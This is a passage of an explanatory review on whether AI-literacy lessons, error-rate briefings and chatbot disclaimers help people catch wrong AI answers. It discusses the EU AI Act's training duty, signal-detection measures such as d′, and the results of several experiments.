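# Does teaching people how AI fails help them catch its errors?

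## What people are taught and how error detection is measured

AI systems sometimes give wrong answers, and often only the user is in a position to notice. A chatbot such as ChatGPT may invent a court case, or a program that reads head scans may miss a bleed, and a person has to decide whether to accept the result. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The usual remedy is teaching. Employers run courses on AI, schools add lessons on it, and developers put a line under the chat window reminding users that the system makes mistakes. This teaching is based on the assumption that people who know how AI fails will catch more of its errors.

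Organisations count training as a safeguard, so it matters whether training helps people catch AI errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a brief citing six court decisions that a language model had made up. They argue that even skilled professionals fall for plausible output, especially when they are short of time or have had little education about where these systems go wrong. A course would have helped those lawyers if their problem was a lack of education, but not if it was a lack of time.

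### The duty to train in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases a legal duty on the assumption. Article 4 applies to "providers" and "deployers", roughly the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. The original wording, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks.

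That duty is now weaker. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still binds providers and deployers, though only to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the recitals, the legislators explain that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. They also point to a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools that governments could draw on.

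The article therefore requires employers in the EU to take measures, but not to show that they work. In *AI literacy*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that organisations record what they taught, to whom and for how long, and evaluate whether the measures met their objectives. Its non-binding syllabus begins with the terms and history of AI, moves on to the technology in use and its particular risks, and ends with training for specific roles, but it does not include practice in catching wrong answers.

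The Act goes a little further for high-risk systems, requiring providers to enable the people who oversee them to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this requirement in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A slide can make someone aware of the bias, but that person may still accept a wrong answer.

### Four kinds of teaching

Researchers have tested several quite different things that they call training, so we shouldn't expect the same result from all of them.

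AI-literacy training is general teaching on how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. It often comes with prompt training, which teaches people to write instructions that get better output from a model. A failure briefing is narrower and tells people, before they use a system, what errors it makes or how often it makes them, for example "this tool is wrong about one time in five". Lessons on failure patterns are narrower still and describe types of task on which a given model is often wrong. One might teach accountants that their model is often wrong when a question draws on more than one table. Practice with feedback involves little explanation. People work through a series of cases in which the AI sometimes errs, and after each case they learn whether it was right.

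To see what each of these could achieve, it helps to spell out what has to happen between knowing that AI errs and catching an error. The user has to:

1. suspect this particular answer;
2. decide to check it;
3. have the skill, or a source, to check it with;
4. believe the check over the AI;
5. supply a better answer.

One of the lawyers might have known that chatbots invent things and still have failed at any point on this list. The false citations looked real. Looking up six cases takes an afternoon or a subscription to a legal database. A lawyer who searched for a case and found nothing might think the search was at fault. After removing the false cases, the lawyer would still need to find real ones for the brief.

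Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, analyse human oversight of AI in a similar way, but focus on professional overseers. An overseer needs cues that something is wrong, and must notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. They list targeted training as a way to help overseers notice cues, and both training and feedback on past outcomes as ways to help them interpret cues. They list neither as a remedy for missing cues, which are common with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a model's fabrications appear in the same fluent and confident language as facts.

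The four kinds of teaching act on different steps:

| Teaching | Where it can act | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| AI-literacy training | Suspicion in general; the decision to check; some methods of checking | Which answer to suspect; knowledge of the subject |
| Failure briefing | Suspicion in general; the decision to check | Which answer to suspect; the means to check it |
| Lessons on failure patterns | Suspicion of particular answers | The means to check; the better answer |
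| Practice with feedback | Suspicion of particular answers; whether to believe one's own check or the AI | Knowledge of the subject, unless the feedback also teaches it |

The table omits prompt training because, although it may reduce the number of wrong answers that reach users, it does little to help them spot the ones that remain. It may even do harm. In a field experiment with management consultants, those given prompt training along with the model did worse on a task beyond the model's ability than those given only the model.

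The success rates of the steps also multiply, which limits what any single lesson can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a user suspects half of the wrong answers and gets through each of the other four steps 70 percent of the time. The user then corrects 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12 percent, of the errors. A lesson that made the user suspect every wrong answer would raise that figure to only 24 percent.

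### Telling discernment from distrust

A user's decision about an AI answer can come out in four ways:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error detection |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviors, which a trust questionnaire does not measure. A person may distrust a system but follow it anyway because the job demands it, or may trust it highly and happen to use it on questions it gets right. Lower trust scores after a course therefore do not show whether people catch more errors.

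Counting the errors people catch is also not enough, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error. The important measure is discernment, meaning how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones, apart from how willing that person is to accept answers in general. The standard tool for measuring the two separately is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

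The idea is simple enough. Each AI answer raises some amount of doubt in the user. Wrong answers raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the two overlap, so that some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look fishy. The user rejects an answer when the doubt passes a certain threshold. Discernment is the distance between the average doubt that wrong answers raise and the average doubt that right answers raise, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

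d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes roughly 1, and 16 percent becomes roughly −1. A d′ of zero means that the user rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and so does no better than chance. For convenience, the formula assumes that doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of answer, which won't hold exactly. If a user rejects all or none of the answers of one kind, z becomes infinite, so researchers adjust the shares slightly. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total number of answers of that kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes this adjustment for a study of how well people tell AI teammates from human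 ones.

Lowering the threshold makes the user reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, but does not change d′. A separate number, c, measures the threshold. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), c is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for those who tend to reject it. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptances where the formula above counts rejections, but d′ is the same because z(1 − p) = −z(p) for any share p.

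### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Each question has only two options, so a user who rejects the AI's answer corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are right when the person works with the AI. Three groups of users see the same answers. The first has had no lesson, the second has had a lesson that makes people more suspicious of every answer, and the third has had a lesson that makes people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

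| Group | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | d′ | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 8 | 8 | 1.03 | 80% |
| General suspicion | 12 | 18 | 1.01 | 74% |
| Better discernment | 12 | 8 | 1.53 | 84% |

Both lessons raise error detection from 40 to 60 percent, so they would look equally good in a study that showed people only wrong answers. But the suspicious users end up with fewer right answers than people who had no lesson, and fewer than the AI alone, because they catch 4 more errors but reject 10 more right answers. Their d′ hardly changes, while c rises from −0.77 to −0.25.

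The example also shows that subtracting one rejection rate from the other can mislead. The gap is 30 points in the untrained group (40 minus 10) and 37.5 points in the suspicious group (60 minus 22.5), so the lesson in general suspicion appears to have improved judgment, although it only shifted the threshold.

However, general suspicion can help or harm accuracy, depending on what people do after they reject an answer and how well they do it. The calculation treats a rejected answer as a reversed answer, but in much real work the user looks up the answer instead. If looking it up always gives the correct answer, team accuracy is 88 percent without a lesson and 92 percent with either lesson, though suspicious users look up 30 answers and discerning users only 20. If the user's own attempt succeeds only half the time, accuracy is 80 percent without a lesson, 77 percent with general suspicion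 and 82 percent with better discernment.

The effect of teaching also depends on how people treat AI advice beforehand. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and misleading headlines. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it correctly disagreed with a person's initial judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases, and when it wrongly disagreed, they kept their own correct answer in 80 percent. With these pooled rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.4, which is low, and a c of about 0.6, which means that people leaned towards rejecting advice.

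Teaching people like these to be generally suspicious of AI would be counterproductive. In one of the datasets, participants had to pick out fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that these participants would have done better simply by taking more of the AI's advice.

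These rates may not apply to chatbots, because they describe cases in which a person disagreed with the AI and had to give up their own answer to take its advice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no answer yet, and may accept the chatbot's far more readily. Chatbot answers are also harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that they can be partly correct. A two-page memo with one false figure, for example, does not fit in any single cell of the two-by-two table. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring each claim separately or by choosing questions with one right answer, but this makes the task less like ordinary use.

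### What a study needs

Earlier research is inconclusive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of measures such as training overseers as seemingly inconsistent. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, which tested many kinds of intervention, and counted 7 with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, 5 with a negative effect and 6 with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. Some of the disagreement may be real, since different lessons can have different effects, but some of it could easily come from experimental designs that don't separate a better ability to recognize when the AI is wrong from a general distrust of it.

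The most basic requirement is a comparison group of people who face the same AI errors without being taught. If trained users catch 12 of 20 errors, that suggests the teaching helped only if untrained users catch fewer. Testing the same people before and after a lesson is a poor substitute, because they may improve just by getting used to the task, or may face harder questions the second time. Ideally, researchers assign the lesson at random, because people who sign up for a course on AI probably differ from those who don't in ways that affect how carefully they check for errors.

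A study must also show participants both right and wrong answers and report what they did with each. Without the right answers, researchers can't calculate d′ or tell apart the two lessons in the worked example.

The need for a realistic error rate is easier to overlook. If the rejection rates from the example stay the same but half of the AI's answers are wrong, as an experimenter might arrange to collect plenty of errors, team accuracy is 65 percent without a lesson and about 69 percent with the lesson in general suspicion. The lesson now appears to help, although it lowered accuracy when 20 percent of answers were wrong. At these rejection rates, it neither helps nor hurts when about 38 percent of answers are wrong, which is well above what most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day. Rare errors also change the task. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited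 to long stretches of passive monitoring, but an experiment in which half the answers are wrong gives their attention no time to wander.

Error detection is harder to measure when the AI's error rate is realistic. At an error rate of 5 percent, someone who judges 40 answers sees only two wrong ones, and d′ for that person is close to meaningless. A user who rejects both gets an adjusted share of 2.5 out of 3, or 83 percent, whereas a user who rejects 20 out of 20 gets 98 percent, although neither missed an error. The experimenter then needs far more participants or far longer sessions, so it is understandable that many use a higher error rate than people would encounter in real life.

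Last, the study needs a delayed test. Ten minutes after a lesson on AI errors, people still have it in mind and may well guess what the experimenter hopes to see. At work, they encounter the wrong answer weeks later, without warning, while doing something else. The AI may also have changed by then, which is one reason the Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training. Such changes affect lessons on failure patterns most, because an update can fix the failure that the lesson described. People who remember the lesson well will then keep rejecting answers that are now correct.

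## Experiments on warnings that the AI may be wrong

The shortest briefing on AI failures is a single sentence, like the warning under a chat window. It takes almost no effort, and it doesn't go out of date when the model is updated. But it can only help people who are able to check the AI's answers and wouldn't otherwise do so.

### An easy diagnosis

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They looked at pictures of tissue samples and judged whether each had more dark or light cells. The split was at least 60 to 40 in every sample except five evenly split ones in the last part of the task, so anyone who looked could usually tell which color was more common. In an earlier study, people working alone misjudged no more than 6 percent of the samples of any kind.

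A simulated AI labelled each of 60 samples as positive or negative. It mislabelled the ten with one particular close split, such as 40 percent dark and 60 percent light. The experimenters then switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more samples alone, to see whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

The first experiment compared ways of telling 175 students the AI's error rate. Students who read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" followed its wrong advice 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who read that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent for those who read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the risk of error than the accuracy.

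Their statistical tests don't support that conclusion. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. It did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group at any point (p = .997 in the second half). According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song found in earlier experiments that people accepted less advice after reading either figure than after reading none, and that it did not matter which figure they read.

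The students also estimated how often the AI was wrong. The uninformed group guessed 22 percent, which was closer to the true 17 percent than the 27 and 35 percent guessed by the groups that had read a figure. Yet the uninformed group followed the most wrong advice. They knew roughly how often the AI failed but lacked the habit of looking at the sample before accepting the label.

In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The warned group followed 17 percent of the AI's wrong advice, compared with about 30 percent for the other group, a significant difference. With the AI switched off, the warned group also repeated the AI's mistake about half as often as the other group.

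The third experiment, with 243 people, used the same warning and added a group who worked without AI throughout. This time the warned group followed 32 percent of the wrong advice and the unwarned group 35 percent, not a significant difference. People without AI misjudged only 4 percent of the same samples. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 15 percent for the warned group, 24 percent for the unwarned group and 6 percent for the group that never had AI. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

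Across the second and third experiments, weighted by group size, warned people followed about 24 percent of the wrong advice and unwarned people about 32 percent. This gap of about 8 points is probably a better estimate of the warning's effect than the 13-point gap in the second experiment alone.

The warnings barely reduced how often people followed the AI's correct advice. On the close samples that the AI labelled correctly, the group told "20% wrong" rejected its advice 7 percent of the time, and the uninformed group 5 percent. The general warning made no difference in the second experiment (6 percent in both groups) and little in the third (5 against 3 percent).

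However, this task was very unlikely to show any harm from the warnings, because someone who distrusts the AI can just look at the picture and see the answer. In the third experiment, people with AI classified about 94 percent of the samples correctly, whether or not they were warned, while people without it classified about 97 percent correctly. The people with AI would have done best to ignore it, which isn't true of most tools that people choose to use.

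### Advice that gets worse

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) used harder tasks in four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others sorted real photographs from AI-generated ones. Everyone first classified 216 images alone, then did so in a second session with advice from a simulated AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90 percent, fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent, then returned to 90.

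Before the second session, all participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use it. The "distrust" group also read that some errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition is useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The experiments therefore compare a strong warning with a mild one.

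The strong warning had almost no effect compared with the mild one. The distrust group rejected 56 percent of the wrong advice and 15 percent of the right advice, while the group given the mild warning rejected 54 and 14 percent. By the formula for discernment given earlier, d′ was 1.19 with the strong warning and 1.17 with the mild one.

Peters and Scharlau use d′ differently, to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. On that measure, correct advice helped the distrust group slightly less than the other group. Wrong advice may also have harmed the distrust group slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments, which used shapes in the laboratory, showed the benefit that Peters and Scharlau had predicted.

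The strong warning also did not protect people when the advice got worse. Both groups' performance fell by about the same amount and recovered when the advice improved. People had noticed the decline, since they reported less trust and more distrust. Unlike performance, these ratings did not return to their old level afterwards, which is another reason not to judge a warning by what people say about their trust.

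### A disclaimer on every answer

The warnings in the experiments above appeared once, before the task, whereas chatbots usually keep theirs on the screen. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a glaring one, such as a colour changed from white to neon green. About half the participants saw the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

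People rated 32 percent of subtle fabrications as inaccurate with the notice, compared with 25 percent without it. For glaring fabrications, the figures were 57 and 48 percent. The notice did not lower ratings of the true answers, which averaged 4.00 out of 5 with it and 3.98 without it. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a warning can help people tell true answers from fabricated ones.

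But the setting was favourable to the notice. Two thirds of the answers were false, and participants had to rate the accuracy of each one, so they couldn't forget to consider it. The questions were also general enough that many people could draw on what they already knew. As Nahar and colleagues point out, greater motivation doesn't help people detect errors unless they have the knowledge to do so. People who saw the notice still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, and they were just as likely to like or share false answers as people who didn't see it.

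In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The experimenters arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong. They tested four versions of the advice, each with about a hundred people. In one version, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

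The analysis covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer resisted 56 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 44 percent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, 71 percent compared with 66 percent. The combined improvement was statistically significant (p = .04), but this was one of many comparisons, and the disclaimer group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than the control group's.

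In the bean-jar task, the same disclaimer mostly made people less willing to follow advice. Counting people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer raised resistance to harmful advice from 39 to 47 percent but lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 80 to 74 percent. Neither change was significant. Taken at face value, they mean that the disclaimer would do more harm than good unless at least 43 percent of the advice was harmful.

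A person can reread a logic question and test the AI's argument against it, but cannot see many of the beans in the bean task. The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they could "verify" an answer only by thinking about it again.

In a classroom experiment by some of the same researchers, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 computer science students used a chatbot tutor. For some of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check. On the question the researchers analysed, many students received poor explanations, and the average mark fell after students used the tutor, even though their confidence rose. Of the students who saw the reminder, 42 percent kept their original answer, compared with 36 percent of those who did not. Because the advice was mostly poor, this difference could reflect either discernment or general distrust of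 the tutor.

### Discernment and wording

The table shows how often people rejected right and wrong advice, without and with the warning, in the experiments that report both. For Vicente and Matute, the figures for right advice cover only the close samples, because the other samples were too easy for a fair comparison.

| Experiment | Warning | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
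|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, first | "20% wrong", once | 71% → 87% | 5% → 7% | 2.2 → 2.6 |
| Second | General, once | 70% → 83% | 6% → 6% | 2.1 → 2.5 |
| Third | General, once | 65% → 68% | 3% → 5% | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Strong instead of mild, once | 54% → 56% | 14% → 15% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | On every answer | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | 0.3 → 0.7 |
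| Bean jars | On every answer | 39% → 47% | 20% → 26% | 0.6 → 0.6 |

The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages, which combine people who always follow the AI with people who never do. Still, discernment rose in three rows and stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other three. Only the bean jar results clearly show general suspicion, so the warnings did not simply make people reject everything.

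Differences between tasks and between samples of people seem to matter at least as much as the wording of the warning. The same general warning, given once, had a clear effect in Vicente and Matute's second experiment but almost none in their third. Another disclaimer, repeated on every answer, improved discernment on logic questions but not on bean jars. Neither kind of warning has a clear advantage in the table, although Peters and Scharlau suggest that a disclaimer shown throughout may work better than one shown only beforehand. They note that in another experiment, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer given before people used a chatbot did not change their attitudes to its output.

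No experiment here directly compares a warning that states an error rate with a general warning. The "20% wrong" message reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 points, and the general warning reduced it by 13 points and then by 3, but the first result came from Spanish-speaking students and the others from people recruited online. Stating an error rate also requires knowing it, and a general chatbot's error rate varies from task to task, so a single figure would be wrong for most tasks.

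An inaccurate warning can do harm. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. This will matter more if developers keep the same disclaimer while the share of wrong answers falls.

In principle, a warning that varies with the answer should work better because it can help people decide which answers to suspect. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people judge accuracy better when a model's answers include phrases expressing uncertainty. Another version of the advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* highlighted the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, but the results were mixed. On the logic questions, people resisted more of the wrong advice (62 percent) and accepted less of the right advice (52 percent). These word probabilities don't measure how likely the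 answer is to be true.

### Whether warnings wear off

People who see the same disclaimer under every answer may well stop reading it. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and expect disclaimers to work best on new users or in short interactions. They did not test this, and their participants saw only four pieces of advice in a session of about ten minutes.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that users have already become blind to AI disclaimers, but the evidence is thin. In a survey of 52 people, a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the measure is doubtful. The survey also did not vary how often people had seen a warning. A disclaimer may also fail by making people more confident in the AI's answer. One respondent said they trusted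 the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

The evidence is mixed on whether a warning keeps working through a single session. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, uninformed students followed more of the wrong advice as the task went on, while those told "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as at the start. In the third experiment, both warned and unwarned people became more compliant. Neither result is much evidence of how an employee would respond after seeing the same warning every working day for a year.

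About half of the participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used chatbots at least weekly, so many in the group without a disclaimer had probably seen one often before. If those earlier disclaimers still worked, the experiment would underestimate a disclaimer's effect on someone who has never seen one. If they had stopped working, the improvement on the logic questions may have come from the new wording and could fade in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to leave a warning in place for some users and remove it for others over several months, then compare how often each group accepts wrong and right answers.

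## Classroom and online experiments on AI-literacy lessons

An AI-literacy lesson should give people a reason to check an AI's answers and show them how, while a warning gives them only the reason. A typical lesson explains that a language model works by predicting the next word, shows some of its mistakes, and gives advice such as looking facts up elsewhere. People who understand why a model makes things up may be better at guessing when it has.

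Early experiments were encouraging. In 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin had people read a short text saying that AI models do worse on data unlike the data they learned from. Puppart and Aru (2025) report in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* that the text significantly reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2022) then studied lessons on machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text on university students. Puppart and Aru say it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they don't give the size of either effect. General suspicion would not reduce under-reliance, so the students must have become better at telling good advice from bad.

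They also point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. In their own experiment, they therefore gave secondary-school pupils real ChatGPT answers.

### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

The participants were 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All of them read a short introduction describing what ChatGPT is good at. The 17 pupils in the control group stopped there, after about a minute. The other 19, chosen at random, read for about three more minutes. The extra text explained next-word prediction and how to write prompts. It also showed screenshots of real mistakes and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It ended by advising pupils to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere.

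The pupils then worked on eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, written for children about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of the eight. Pupils either accepted the solution or rejected it and chose from four other answers.

Those who had read the lesson accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 percent in the control group, a difference that was not significant. But they rejected significantly more of the right solutions, 36.8 percent compared with 19.1 percent (p = .025).

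Puppart and Aru conclude that the lesson did not reduce over-reliance, but their sample is too small to settle that. Based on their means and standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The increase in under-reliance is more certain, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points.

The group means give a rough d′, the measure of discernment. For the pupils who read the lesson, it is z(0.513) − z(0.368) = 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.37. The table compares this with the control group's d′ and shows how often pupils would decide correctly, by accepting a right solution or rejecting a wrong one, at two error rates.

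| | Control text | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c (higher means readier to reject) | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Right decisions when half the advice is wrong | 63% | 57% |
| Right decisions when a tenth is wrong | 77% | 62% |

On these figures, the lesson made pupils more likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, and halved their discernment. It would help only if more than about 71 percent of the advice were wrong.

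This calculation is only an illustration, because each pupil saw just four solutions of each kind. If the pupils who read the lesson had accepted ten more of the 76 correct solutions they saw together, their d′ would have matched the control group's. The experiment gives little reason to think that such lessons usually damage judgment.

### Why the pupils rejected good advice

The text may explain the extra rejections. It listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses and said that ChatGPT sometimes fails even on simple problems. That was true, but it applied to all eight puzzles, so it gave pupils as much reason to doubt the four right solutions as the four wrong ones.

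Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson created a general aversion to ChatGPT, since that should have reduced over-reliance as well. The results give their argument some support. If the lesson had only shifted the threshold for rejecting advice, the rise in under-reliance to 37 percent would have come with a fall in over-reliance from 56 to about 35 percent. Over-reliance was actually 49 percent, but with so few pupils, chance could explain the difference.

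The lesson does not seem to have made pupils think harder. Those who read it spent an average of 1.56 minutes on each decision, compared with 1.64 minutes in the control group. More time would not necessarily have helped, because pupils who spent longer on the solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong.

The pupils may also have already known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. After reading, the lesson group felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. This fits one of the experiments on warnings, in which people who had read nothing about an AI's accuracy guessed its error rate quite well but still followed its bad advice.

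Even when pupils correctly rejected a wrong solution, they usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they chose the right answer after 22 of 69 such rejections, or 32 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Overall, the pupils got 43 percent of the puzzles right, but would have got 50 percent right by accepting everything ChatGPT offered.

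The design of the experiment contributed to this poor result. When a pupil rejected ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the options shown next so that the pupil couldn't choose it anyway. A pupil who rejected a right answer therefore always got the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, a pupil who doubts a right answer can work through the problem and return to that answer.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

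A longer lesson with more practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) held a two-hour workshop for pupils in grades 8 and 9, typically aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make errors, then practised in small groups. For each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

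Two days later, these pupils and a control group who had not attended the workshop each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem was on paper and came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed. The other half were underspecified: they left out something important and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The pupils did not know that the prompts differed in this way.

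Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent in the control group. Together, these rates suggest that pupils accepted an underspecified prompt without trying to repair it roughly 21 percent of the time after the workshop and 48 percent of the time without it.

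This is a large change in behaviour, but the final answers improved only a little. Clerc and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the answers, after checking that its scores agreed with human markers' scores. The workshop group averaged 11.38 out of 20 and the control group 10.29 (p = .040). Asking another question doesn't help much if the pupil doesn't know what to ask or can't turn the reply into a good explanation.

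The workshop may also have made pupils somewhat more reluctant to accept prompts of any kind. Pupils who took it accepted 74.4 percent of the good prompts, compared with 79.2 percent in the control group, though this could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from bad ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but this difference was not significant either (p = .150).

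However, rejecting a good prompt did less harm after the workshop. Pupils in the control group scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they accepted it. The workshop group showed no such drop, presumably because the pupils had learned what a prompt needs to contain. Suspicion does less harm when people have a sensible next step, and the Estonian pupils had none.

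None of these figures gives the share of wrong chatbot answers that pupils accepted. The closest measure is the pupils' judgment of whether each answer was correct. The workshop group's judgments depended more on prompt quality than the control group's did (p = .012). Bad prompts tended to produce bad answers, so this difference is indirect evidence that the workshop helped pupils recognise bad answers.

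The comparison between the groups is also weaker than in the Estonian experiment, because Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random. They assigned whole classes by timetable, so one class with a good science teacher could account for part of the difference. Their statistical models allow for each pupil answering several problems, but not for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and lessons.

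Missing pupils may also have biased the comparison. Of the 162 who took part, 27 attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. That left 76 pupils in the workshop group and 40 in the control group. The control group had only one session, so its pupils could not drop out between sessions. If the 27 absentees were less diligent than their classmates, losing them made the workshop look more effective than it was. This could easily produce a difference of one point out of 20, but the doubling of follow-up questions is harder to explain this way.

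### Short lessons for adults

Adults outside school are more likely to get a video or an online tutorial than a two-hour workshop. Researchers often judge such lessons by asking people how much they have learned. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work for this, including *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025), which used short videos. Three recent randomized experiments measured more than self-reported learning, but only one showed people wrong answers.

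*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment as a follow-up study. The researchers assigned 604 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The "machines" video explained how language models generate text and was the closest to an ordinary AI-literacy lesson. Of the other two, one presented the models as tools and the other as companions.

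Participants then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that diving at the sunken city of Port Royal was possible and then that the authorities had completely banned it.

The videos had no significant effect on how often people agreed with Theta overall. The rate was 75 percent after the "machines" video and 76 percent with no video. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones (80 percent versus 71 percent), which gives a d′ of about −0.3, worse than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants already held the false beliefs that appeared in the wrong answers.

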